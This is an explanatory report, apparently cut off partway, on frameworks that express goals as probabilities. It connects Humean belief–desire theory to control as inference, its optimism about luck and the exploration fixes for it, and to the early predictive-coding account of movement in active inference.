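# Goals written as beliefs: control as inference, active inference and return-conditioned policies

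## Beliefs, desires and how to tell them apart in a machine

Philosophers commonly explain an action by citing a belief about how things are and a desire about how they should be. Decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards) similarly separate probabilities from values. Over the past two decades, researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have developed several frameworks that express goals in terms of probabilities. In control as inference, the modeller assumes that the agent has succeeded and infers which actions are likely given that assumption. In active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, the agent has a probability distribution over what it will observe and acts to bring those observations about. A return-conditioned policy is a model that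 predicts actions from scores. Its user gives it a high score and lets the system act on the prediction. It is not obvious whether such systems have no desires or only represent them as beliefs, and finding out requires a fairly exact account of how desires differ from beliefs.

### The Humean theory of motivation

The standard account comes from David Hume, who wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Later philosophers developed a family of theories from this line. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that these theories share a core of three claims: explaining instrumental action (doing one thing to bring about another) requires both a belief and a desire, desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force.

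The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* illustrates these claims with a woman who has an infection and believes that an antibiotic will cure it. That belief alone does not move her to take the pill, however certain she is. Once she also wants to be cured, taking the pill makes sense. If she then decides that her infection is viral, she still wants to be cured, but that desire no longer leads her to take the pill. Belief and desire therefore play different roles, and a Humean would add that no further fact about antibiotics could amount to wanting to be well.

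According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, in 1963 Davidson called the belief and the desire together a "primary reason". He argued, against philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, that such a reason can cause the action. This matters for machines because one can look for causes inside a system. Davidson also used "desire" broadly, and his term "pro-attitude" covers approval, preference and even the judgement that an act is one's duty. Junker and colleagues adopt this broad sense, which makes the Humean position easier to hold because anything in a system that favours some outcomes over others is a candidate for a desire, however little it resembles a craving.

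Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the best-known argument for the view. It rests on direction of fit, the idea that a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to change. If the woman believes that her infection has cleared and a test comes back positive, she should change her belief. If she wants the infection to have cleared, the same result doesn't make her desire wrong, and the infection has to change. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves, among other things, having a goal. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit, and being in such a state is desiring. He concludes that nobody acts on a motivating reason without a desire.

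Critics reply that no single notion of "fit" supports all three steps, and the notion is indeed unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives, but notes that philosophers disagree about what the comparison literally means. On one reading, beliefs ought to match the world and the world ought to match desires. On another, the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause the states of affairs that satisfy them. The causal reading is much easier to check in a machine, because an engineer can change an input and watch which part of the system changes.

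Sinhababu's version of the theory goes further than Smith's by claiming that reasoning can change desires only if some desire is already among its premises. If he is right, facts alone never give anyone a new basic goal, and we can test this directly on an artificial system.

### Beliefs that motivate, and besires

Anti-Humeans deny at least one of the three claims. Most often, they hold that some beliefs move people on their own. *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Holton, 2009) contrasts Hume, who thought that a belief by itself will not move an agent, with Kant, who thought that judging an act morally right could be enough. In the antibiotic case, the woman might take the pill because she judges that she ought to look after her health, without any particular desire playing a part. A Humean will answer that the judgement moves her only because she already cares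 about doing what she ought, or that the judgement is itself a pro-attitude, and the disagreement is then nearly a matter of terminology.

Other philosophers propose single states with both directions of fit, called "besires". A besire that one should keep a promise would represent a fact, and be open to revision by evidence about it, while also disposing its owner to keep the promise. The difficulty is that a mismatch with the world should change a belief but leave a desire in place, and one state cannot both change and persist with respect to the same thing. Defenders can reply that the two halves concern different things (the fact that one ought to keep the promise, and the keeping of it), so no single observation requires the same half to both change and persist.

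An anti-Humean can keep the idea of direction of fit. Junker and colleagues point out that one can deny that desires are a separate class of mental state and still accept that sometimes a mental state changes to match the world and sometimes the world changes to match the state. The anti-Humean must then explain, without appealing to desires, when each happens.

### Believing something good, expecting it to happen

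People use the slogan "desires are beliefs" for two quite different theses. The older one, perhaps Socrates's, is that to desire something is to believe it good. On this view, the woman's wish to be cured is her belief that being cured would be good. David Lewis's proof against identifying desire with belief targets this thesis. Gregory's *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends a closely related thesis, that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do.

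The other thesis is that to desire something is to expect it. The frameworks that write goals as probabilities make this claim. Friston and colleagues state it in a 2015 paper that Junker and colleagues quote: "preferred outcomes are simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". This thesis doesn't involve any notion of goodness, which is an advantage when the subject is a rat or a computer program. A rat surely wants to get away from a cat, but it probably has no concept of the good.

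Taken literally, the thesis that desires are expectations is false of people. A patient may expect a relapse and dread it, or want a cure that she thinks unlikely. Defining a desire as an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment doesn't help. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. His expectation fulfils itself, but he didn't want to fault. One could reply that a desire has the *function* of producing its object, whereas the tennis player's belief produces the fault by accident. On that account, though, an expectation that a designer installed to produce behaviour looks like a desire after all.

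Defenders of the expectation thesis can also argue that the relevant expectations are special, because the agent keeps them despite contrary evidence and acts to make them true. Whether expectations alone can then explain action is central to the dispute over predictive processing, the theory that the brain's one basic operation is to predict its inputs and reduce the error.

The word "belief" is also misleading here. In Bayesian statistics, a belief is any probability distribution over a set of possibilities. Junker and colleagues stress that a belief in this sense has no built-in direction of fit. The system around it determines whether the belief is changed to match the world or the world is changed to match the belief. Calling a goal a "prior belief" therefore doesn't settle whether it behaves like a belief in the ordinary sense.

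### Goals and intelligence

Whether a machine's goals are beliefs matters because it affects whether a capable system might correct its own goals. If a goal is a belief, a system that learns more might revise a bad goal as it revises its other errors. If goals are separate from beliefs, better knowledge gives no such assurance. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued for the second view with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He draws support from Hume but says that the thesis "does not presuppose" the Humean theory, and he gives three ways it could hold even if some beliefs do motivate. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs, high intelligence might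 not bring those beliefs with it, or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, yet which pursues any goal its builders choose. The forum essay *the domain of orthogonality* objects that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the combinations Bostrom allows. The objection works only if intelligent agents are bound to discover those truths, which Bostrom's second possibility denies. Both sides have in mind beliefs about what is good. If a goal is instead an expectation about what will happen, evidence would pull it towards whatever usually happens, which may be bad.

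### A choice between two options

The following example introduces the small vocabulary that the frameworks share. An agent must choose once between a safe option that always yields 3 and a gamble that yields 4 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 2.

The *state* is the situation the agent is in (here there is only one), and an *action* is something it can do there (here, two things). The number it receives is the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, or over what remains of it. Here the agent makes only one choice, so the return equals the reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If a policy picks the gamble with probability g, its average return is 3(1 − g) + 2g, or 3 − g, which is highest when it never gambles. However, only the gamble can pay 4, the highest single payoff.

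The even odds belong to the *world model*, the part of the system that gives the probability of each result of each action. The payoffs 3, 4 and 0 belong to the goal, to the extent that they measure what the agent wants. In a conventional reinforcement learner, an engineer can change either without changing the other. They are harder to separate by observing only the agent's choices. An agent that takes the gamble over the sure 3 may believe that the gamble pays out more than three times in four, or it may have the odds right and value a 4 more than twice as much as a 3.

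Beliefs change by Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the gamble: it is fair, or it is generous and pays 4 three times in four. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each hypothesis before looking, say one half. The *likelihood* is the probability of what it then sees if a given hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

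The agent watches the gamble once, and it pays 4. That result has probability 0.75 under the generous hypothesis and 0.5 under the fair one, so the posterior for "generous" is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6. A goal written as a prior would be updated in the same way unless something prevented it.

The last piece is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

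KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x) ]

The sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters, since the divergence is about 0.144 with the fair gamble as q and the generous one as p, but about 0.131 with the roles reversed. If an outcome has probability zero under p but not under q, the divergence is infinite. Active inference uses this quantity to compare the outcomes an agent predicts with the outcomes its modeller has specified as preferred.

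### Four questions to put to a system

Junker and colleagues propose two features that identify a state in a computational model as a desire. The system uses the state as a benchmark for choosing between policies, and updates it independently of its beliefs about how the environment works. Their example is an agent that prefers to see red and dislikes blue. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly learns that its world is blue, but its preference for red doesn't change. They argue that such an agent has a belief and a desire in the Humean sense, whatever its designers call them.

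Those two marks, together with direction of fit, give four questions to ask of any of the frameworks. The list is this report's own way of comparing them and is not established in the literature. The account of each case ends with the answers.

1. Where does the goal sit? The thing to find is whatever the system scores or selects its actions by. It may have a component of its own, or it may lie mixed into the numbers that encode how the world works.
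2. Does evidence about the world revise it? A belief should give way to contrary observations and a desire need not.
3. Can someone swap the goal while the world model stays fixed? If the goal can only change when the predictions change too, the two are not independent.
4. Does the goal distort the system's predictions? An agent whose wish for a 4 raises its estimate of the chance of a 4 has let one state do two jobs.

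An agent fits the Humean pattern if its goal is stored in a separate component, isn't revised in response to observations, can easily be swapped for another, and doesn't distort the agent's predictions. An agent may also meet only some of these conditions. For example, its goal may have its own place in the code but drift with what the agent observes.

A household thermostat passes on every count. Its set point has its own dial, a cold room does not lower the set point, anyone can change it without touching the thermometer, and the thermometer reads 16 degrees whether the dial is at 18 or 25. Some readers will think this a reason to distrust the questions. Under certain theories, a desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, or to have one's attention drawn to reasons for the thing desired, and no thermostat has either disposition. The questions suit the action-based theory, on which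 a state is a desire because of its part in producing action. Smith defends this theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is the most widely held.

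## Control as inference: treating success as something already observed

Control as inference assumes that success has already been observed and uses Bayes' rule to infer the actions that led to it, whereas a planner normally searches for actions that would lead to success. The posterior over actions is the agent's policy. Because the goal enters the calculation as evidence, any method for computing posteriors can, at least in principle, be used for planning.

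### Origins

Control engineers have long known that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the equations for steering a system optimally mirror those for estimating its hidden state from noisy measurements. In 2003 Hagai Attias linked control and inference more generally, with a planner that treats the goal as something the agent has observed and searches for the most probable actions leading up to it. In 2006 Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey made the policy an unknown parameter of a probabilistic model and adjusted it to make reward as likely as possible.

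Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen came to the same territory from control theory. In Todorov's "linearly solvable" problems, the agent doesn't choose from a list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and pays for every departure from the passive dynamics, the probabilities with which the system would move if nobody steered it. The price is the KL divergence between the chosen and the passive probabilities, which gives this family of methods the name KL control. Write p(s′ | s) for the passive dynamics, u(s′ | s) for the chosen ones and r(s) for the reward of being in state s. The agent maximises the sum over time of

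r(s) − KL( u(· | s) ‖ p(· | s) )

and its best choice is to reweight the passive dynamics (∝ means "proportional to"):

u(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) z(s′), where z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

The number z(s) measures how desirable a state is. Its equation has no maximum over actions, so it is linear and ordinary linear algebra can solve it. Kappen's path-integral control, a similar method for continuous motion, simulates many random runs of the unsteered system and gives exponentially more weight to runs with higher reward. Both methods multiply a probability by the exponential of a reward, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

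*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) combined these lines of work in a single model, and both users and critics of the framework usually start from this version.

### From reward to probability

Levine begins with a world model, p(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. Before a goal is added, every action is equally likely, so the model can describe what happens to an agent but gives no reason to choose one action over another.

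He then adds an *optimality variable* O at every time step. It is an invented yes-or-no event whose probability rises with the reward:

p(O = yes | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

The probability of "success", exp(r), can't exceed 1, so the rewards can't exceed 0. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them meets this condition without changing the choices. In the two-option choice, the safe payoff of 3 becomes −1 and the gamble's payoffs of 4 and 0 become 0 and −4, so the probabilities of success are 0.37, 1 and 0.02. Skipping the subtraction and treating exp(r) as a weight gives the same policy and keeps the numbers easier to follow.

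The exponential is useful because it turns sums into products, though Levine concedes that it may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice". A return is a sum of rewards, the probability that every step succeeds is a product of probabilities, and exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) equals exp(r₁ + r₂).

Next comes the conditioning. Suppose that O was "yes" at every step, and apply Bayes' rule to whole trajectories, a trajectory τ being one complete sequence of states and actions:

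p(τ | O = yes throughout) ∝ p(τ) × exp(return of τ)

If the world is deterministic, meaning each action has exactly one result, all possible trajectories start out equally likely and the one with the highest return ends up the most probable.

To get a policy out of this, one works backwards from the last step, computing β(s, a), the probability that every step from here on succeeds if the agent is in s and takes a. The policy then picks each action with probability proportional to its β. Taking logarithms, with Q(s, a) = log β(s, a), makes the usual quantities of reinforcement learning appear:

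V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

and, in a deterministic world,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

The last of these is the Bellman equation, the field's usual recursion, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Here V is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the Q-values, a "soft" maximum, whereas the standard version takes the largest Q. Q-values of 3 and 2 give a V of 3.31, while 30 and 20 give almost exactly 30.

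Because the maximum is soft, the policy doesn't simply maximise reward. Levine shows that in a deterministic world it maximises the expected return plus the entropy of its own choices,

E[ Σ r ] + Σ H(π(· | s)), where H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero for a policy that always does the same thing in a given state, and largest for one that chooses uniformly at random. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart developed before Levine's synthesis, maximises expected reward plus entropy. Engineers control the trade-off between the two with a temperature α, replacing r by r/α. As α falls towards zero, the entropy term loses its influence and, in a deterministic world, the objective becomes the ordinary one. Some randomness is useful in practice because it makes an agent try different actions and tends to stabilise learning. Widely used algorithms such as soft Q-learning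 belong to this family.

### Inferring good luck

The derivation goes wrong in the two-option choice because the gamble's outcome is random. Conditioning on success gives the safe option a weight of e³ ≈ 20.1 and the gamble a weight of 0.5 × (e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 27.8, the average over its two outcomes. The policy therefore takes the gamble 27.8 / 47.9 ≈ 58% of the time, although the gamble pays less on average. Doubling every payoff should make a good agent favour the safe option more strongly, but it raises the share of gambles to 79%.

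The posterior also covers how the gamble turns out. Given that the agent gambled and succeeded, the probability that it won is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or about 98%, even though the coin in the world model is still fair.

Levine traces the trouble to the recursion. With random outcomes it becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

The largest term dominates an average of exponentials, so a single excellent outcome can outweigh several terrible ones that are just as likely. He warns that an agent following this rule may take extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward.

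The reason is not specific to the exponential. Success is evidence about everything that contributed to it, including luck. Someone who hears that a friend left a casino richer than she entered should become more confident both that she placed a bet and that the bet paid off. That inference about the past is sound, but a person deciding whether to bet needs the probability that a bet would pay off if she placed it, which a past win at a fair table doesn't change. Conditioning on success mixes these two kinds of reasoning, and models that condition on a high return can make the same mistake. The error compounds over many steps. If an agent takes the gamble ten times in a row, its true chance of winning every time is about one in a thousand, but its chance under the conditioned model is 83%.

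This optimism would be justified if, as in KL control, the agent could bias the coin and incur a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the biased coin and the fair one. Raising its chance of winning from 50% to 98% would incur a penalty of about 0.60 and give an average payoff of 3.93, for a net value of 3.33, which is log 27.8. Any other bias would give a lower net value. The gamble would then be worth more than the safe 3. Levine similarly describes plain conditioning as assuming that the agent can influence the dynamics, with a penalty, as well as its own actions.

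### Holding the world fixed

His remedy is to withdraw that assumption. *Variational inference* replaces a posterior that is hard to compute with the closest member of some simpler family of distributions, measuring closeness by KL divergence. Levine restricts the family to distributions in which the next state follows the true dynamics, so that only the policy can vary. The recursion changes in one place,

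Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

and the average of exponentials gives way to a plain average. In the example, the agent now chooses its probability of gambling, g, to maximise its average payoff, 3 − g, plus the entropy of the choice. The weights become e³ ≈ 20.1 for the safe option and e² ≈ 7.4 for the gamble, and the agent picks the safe option 73% of the time. If it does gamble, it expects to win half the time. Lowering the temperature now helps: with every payoff doubled, it picks the safe option 88% of the time.

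Calling this inference is somewhat odd, though. The exact posterior leads the agent to gamble, and the corrected policy comes from a different distribution (the KL divergence is about 0.56 in the example). The agent chooses better because it discards part of what its model implies. Levine finds the remedy "a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from the framework, but then shows that it is a legitimate form of variational inference. In its defense, the restriction reflects the fact that the agent affects the world only through its actions. But conditioning on success doesn't supply that fact, so the agent needs it as a separate assumption.

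### Which kind of inference is planning?

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, point out that researchers have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. Marginal inference, the kind used above, sums over all trajectories. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over outcomes. In the two-option choice, all three favour the gamble. MAP, for instance, compares 20.1 for the safe option with 0.5 × e⁴ ≈ 27.3 for a gamble that wins.

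Each calculation maximises the same "energy" term, which contains the dynamics and the rewards, plus an entropy term that differs between calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that planning has its own entropy term. Marginal inference uses the joint entropy of actions and outcomes, H(s′, a | s), while planning uses only the entropy of outcomes given the action, H(s′ | a, s). The difference is the entropy of the policy, H(a | s). Removing it makes sense because an agent picks its own actions, so randomness in that choice should not raise the value. In the example, marginal inference values the starting position at log 47.9 ≈ 3.87, which is more than either option is worth, while the planning version gives the value of the better option.

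This correction does not remove the optimism about luck. The quantity that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues maximise is (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × return)], where λ is a risk parameter. At λ = 1 the gamble still scores 3.33 against 3, and with the policy's entropy gone the agent gambles every time. One can rearrange their objective to show what λ does:

expected return − (1/λ) × KL( assumed dynamics ‖ true dynamics )

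So 1/λ sets how heavily the objective penalises assuming good luck. At λ = 1 the gamble is worth taking, but below about 0.61 the safe option is better. As λ approaches zero, the penalty weight becomes infinite, so the assumed dynamics must equal the true ones and the objective becomes ordinary expected reward. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to active inference and presents it as the answer to "optimistic inference", but the correction yields expected reward only if the dynamics are also fixed or λ is close to zero. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) restates the same correction in terms of free energy, where it appears as an added term that penalises a random policy.

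Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, offer a way to compare the variants. They average uncertain quantities with the function (1/β) log E[exp(β × value)], which gives the plain average when β is near 0, the best case when β is infinite and the worst case when β is minus infinity. They use separate values of β for actions and next states. The table applies their scheme to the two-option choice, where the agent by default picks either option with equal chance.

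| Method | β for actions | β for next states | Value of the gamble | How often it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning on success | 1 | 1 | 3.33 | 58% |
| Conditioning with the dynamics fixed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 27% |
| Planning inference, λ = 1 | ∞ | 1 | 3.33 | always |
| Planning inference, λ near 0 (ordinary expected reward) | ∞ | 0 | 2 | never |
| Worst-case planning | ∞ | −∞ | 0 | never |

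Optimism about actions is harmless because the agent can choose the best one, but it cannot choose how the coin lands. The trouble arises because plain conditioning treats the action and the coin the same way.

Planning also differs from marginal MAP when the world is random. Suppose the agent sees the coin land before choosing. If it gambles on a win and takes the safe option otherwise, it averages 3.5, but an agent that must commit beforehand averages at most 3. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call the ability to respond to such outcomes reactivity. In one task they built, an agent can reduce its need to react only by giving up reward. Their planning algorithm kept full reactivity and earned 1, while a strong planner based on marginal MAP avoided situations that would require it to react and earned 0.33.

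They also generated 5,000 small random problems, with a single all-or-nothing reward at the end, and varied how random the dynamics were. At high randomness their algorithm beat every other type of inference, even though it is only approximate. At low randomness, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better. This fits the theory that MAP, marginal MAP and planning coincide in a deterministic world, where an approximate planner has no advantage to offset its approximation errors. On six domains from a 2011 planning competition, the new methods were competitive on the four that are nearly deterministic and clearly ahead of the marginal MAP planner on the two noisier ones. None of the six was as random as the synthetic problems on which their algorithm did best, so the evidence for its advantage in very noisy settings comes only from small artificial examples.

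### Not knowing the world

So far the agent has known the probabilities governing its environment. In reinforcement learning it usually has to learn them, and O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the framework neglects the agent's *epistemic* uncertainty, its ignorance about which world it is in. The fixed-dynamics correction doesn't help, because it concerns luck in a world whose probabilities are already known.

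The example has N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second always gives +2 or always gives −2, and the agent considers these equally likely. All the others give slightly less than 1. Over many rounds, it is sensible to try the second action once. If the reward is +2, the agent keeps taking that action, and if it is −2, the agent has received 3 less than the first action would have given and never takes the second again. This strategy has an average *regret* of 1.5, which is its shortfall in total reward against an agent that knew the right action from the start.

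Soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm derived from control as inference, scores an action by its estimated average reward. That average is 0 for the unknown action and roughly 1 for each of the others. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, the algorithm tries the unknown action about once in 270 rounds. A sharper policy makes this worse, because actions with low averages become exponentially unlikely. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the regret of soft Q-learning grows in proportion to N even with the best temperature, and would typically grow exponentially. They find a regret of 2 for Thompson sampling, an old method that draws one possible world at random from the agent's posterior and acts as if it were real.

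They repair the framework with K-learning, an algorithm O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. It keeps the exponential but averages it over the agent's uncertainty about the value of each action. With a temperature of 1, the unknown action then gets a weight of 0.5 × (e² + e⁻²) ≈ 3.8, against 2.7 for each of the others. With a temperature of 0.2 and 100 actions, the agent tries the unknown action 43% of the time, while soft Q-learning would try it about once in 15,000 rounds. K-learning's regret in the example is at most 2.2. In larger problems, it adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent takes that action more often. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) derives K-learning by giving the agent an exponential, risk-seeking utility over its uncertainty about the world, and notes that the usual values return once that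 uncertainty has gone and the temperature falls to zero.

K-learning thus relies on the same average of exponentials that misled the agent about the coin, but here the optimism is better justified. An unknown payoff is fixed and a single try can reveal it, so an optimistic agent can learn something it can use in every later round. Optimism about a fair coin has no such benefit, because the coin stays fair however often the agent tosses it.

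O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the difference on a task called DeepSea, an N-by-N grid in which the agent drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that goes right at every step reaches the reward in the bottom corner. An agent that explores by acting randomly needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with N. Thompson sampling and K-learning kept working as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. The pattern was the same when they replaced the tables of values with neural networks.

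O'Donoghue and colleagues say that the algorithms can still perform extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. A supporter of Levine's version may reply that the optimality variable's probabilities are a device for deriving algorithms, and that nobody intended them as estimates of which action is best. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept this as a valid use of the framework, but they object that words such as "optimality" and "posterior" suggest an agent that has reasoned about what it doesn't know, when the calculation contains no such reasoning.

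*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) treats control as inference in the literal sense. It replaces the invented success event, whose probability is stipulated, with the real event that the best policy for the actual world, whichever world that is, would pass through a given state and take a given action there. An agent with a prior over possible worlds can assign this event a genuine posterior probability.

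Their example is a chain of L states, with a final reward of +1 or −1, equally likely. At each state the agent can move right for a tiny penalty or leave. Soft Q-learning moves right with probability one half at each state, so it needs about 2^L episodes to reach the end. An agent that estimates separately for each state whether moving right is best, and samples its action accordingly, does equally badly because it chooses afresh at each state. At the fifth state, the agent should instead estimate the probability that moving right is best *given that the first four moves were also best*. Moving right is best only if the final reward is +1, so an agent that has come this far on that assumption should keep going. An agent that acts on this conditional probability reaches the end in two episodes on average.

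Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling, averaged over its random draws, exactly matches their probability. Computing the probability directly is intractable, so they approximate it with an optimisation problem called VAPOR. They prove a regret bound for VAPOR that is within a factor of √L of the best achievable, where L is the episode length, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than both Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks matched the peak score of an otherwise identical agent in about half as many frames. This version makes several further approximations, so the Atari result is weaker support for the theory than the chain or grid results.

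*EUBRL* (2025) adds a yes-or-no "uncertainty" variable alongside Levine's optimality variable. When the probability of uncertainty is high, the agent's reward comes mostly from exploring what it doesn't know, and when it is low, the agent exploits what it has learned. This is meant to keep the agent from relying on reward estimates that are still poor.

### The four questions

The goal enters the model through its own factor, exp(r(s, a)). Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, describe the optimality variables as exogenous additions to an otherwise unbiased model of the world, whereas active inference writes the goal into the model's predictions. Levine notes that one can delete the optimality variable and attach the weight exp(r) directly to each state and action, which suggests that the variable served only to bring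 the reward into the model.

Evidence about the world doesn't change the weight a reward gets. An agent that keeps losing the gamble can lower its estimate of the odds, but the reward of 4 keeps its weight of e⁴. The observation of success is fixed too, because the modeller sets O to "yes" in advance and no run of failures changes it, whereas a real observation could have gone either way. The version of Tarbouriech and colleagues is closer to an ordinary belief, because the agent learns the rewards and what it sees changes the probability that an action is optimal. But "optimal" still means "earns the most reward", and nothing the agent sees can change that standard.

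An engineer can easily change the goal by replacing the rewards, leaving p(s′ | s, a) alone and running the recursion again. If the gamble's reward of 4 became 2, the fixed-dynamics agent would gamble 12% of the time instead of 27%, although the coin would still be fair. But Q and V combine rewards with probabilities, so a system that had stored only those values, or only the finished policy, would have no separate goal to replace.

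Whether the goal distorts predictions depends on the version. Plain conditioning leaves the world model at 50% but produces a posterior of 98% for the same coin, and the agent's choices follow the posterior. The 98% correctly describes how the gamble went given that the agent succeeded, but using it as a forecast is wishful thinking. With the dynamics fixed, both numbers are 50%, and the agent fits the Humean pattern on all four counts. This is because Levine's correction lets the assumed success change only the agent's own actions, a restriction that doesn't apply to ordinary evidence.

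## Movement and the dark room: action driven by predictions alone

Control as inference still treats the goal as something separate, because someone has to supply the rewards. The early form of active inference is more radical and does without rewards. Junker and colleagues call it "optimistic" to distinguish it from later models with explicit preferences. It holds that the brain has predictions and nothing else that could count as a goal. A person lifts her arm because her brain predicts the sensations of a lifted arm, and her body then makes the prediction true. If that is right, expectations can fill the whole role that Humeans assign to desires.

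### Predicting a movement that has not happened

The proposal extends an older account of perception. Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the nineteenth century that the brain must infer the causes of its sensations, since the eye supplies much less than we see. Predictive coding is a scheme for making such inferences in layers. Higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back the *prediction error*, the difference between the prediction and what they received. The higher areas then use the errors to revise their predictions until the predictions match the input. In reading, for example, the brain uses the meaning of a phrase to predict its words, the words to predict letters, and the letters to predict lines and edges.

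*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) applies the scheme to movement. A prediction error can disappear because either the prediction or the input changes. On this account, to lift an arm, the motor cortex sends down a prediction of *proprioception*, the signals from muscles and joints that indicate their position. The spinal cord compares this prediction with the signals that arrive, and the difference excites motor neurons, which contract the muscle until the two match. The knee jerk uses the same circuit. A tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle while the prediction stays the same, receptors signal the sudden lengthening, and the muscle contracts until the receptors return to their original state. In a voluntary movement, the prediction changes and the reflex moves the body to match it.

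Conventional theories of motor control need an inverse model, which turns a desired sensation into muscle commands, and a forward model, which predicts the sensations that the commands will cause. In active inference, a single model predicts the sensations and reflexes produce the commands. Many conventional theories also need a cost function that scores possible movements. Adams and colleagues replace it with "prior beliefs about desired trajectories", though these beliefs still seem to include a preference, since the trajectories are "desired".

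Experiments can partly test whether the brain sends predictions or commands to the muscles. A command should have the same effect on a muscle whatever the limb's position, whereas a prediction describes where the limb will be, so which muscle has to contract depends on where the limb is now. Adams and colleagues cite experiments in which Michael Graziano stimulated single points in the motor cortex of monkeys. The same point activated the biceps or the triceps depending on how far the arm was bent, and half a second of stimulation moved the arm to a particular place from any starting position. That looks more like a goal than a command. But the stimulation was unnatural, and other researchers found that it can take over the cortex's whole output, so the results may be weak evidence about ordinary movement.

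Adams and colleagues rely more on anatomy. If predictive coding is right, ascending fibres in the visual system carry errors and descending fibres carry predictions. The ascending fibres have narrow targets and drive them strongly, while the descending fibres spread widely and mostly modulate activity already under way. Adams and colleagues find that descending motor fibres resemble descending visual fibres on most of their tests. For example, a fibre from the cortex to the spinal cord contacts motor neurons belonging to several muscle groups. The cortical layers where these fibres begin fit the pattern less well, because descending motor fibres start mainly in the upper layers, as ascending visual fibres do.

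This evidence counts against muscle-by-muscle commands, but much less against other theories in which the brain sets a target and leaves the details to reflexes. According to threshold control theory, an older rival, descending signals set the length at which a muscle's stretch reflex begins to act, and that threshold isn't a prediction of anything. Vance, though a supporter of predictive processing, raises problems for the reflex account in *Action Prevents Error* and proposes that action prevents prediction errors instead of cancelling them after they arise.

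Speed is one reason to prevent prediction errors instead of correcting them. The philosopher Colin Klein points out in a short unpublished note, *Predictive Processing* (2020), that someone facing a lion can't wait for several rounds of prediction and correction. A system can speed up the process by sending richer error signals, but a signal rich enough to correct the prediction in one round carries as much information as the original sensation. Predictive coding then loses the reduction in signalling that made it attractive.

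### What precision decides

A prediction error doesn't indicate whether to change the prediction or move the arm. In active inference the answer depends on *precision*, the inverse of variance, which measures how reliable the system takes a prediction or a signal to be. Suppose the brain predicts an arm angle of 60 degrees while the arm hangs at 0. The estimate is an average weighted by the two precisions:

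estimate = (precision of prediction × 60 + precision of signal × 0) / (sum of the precisions)

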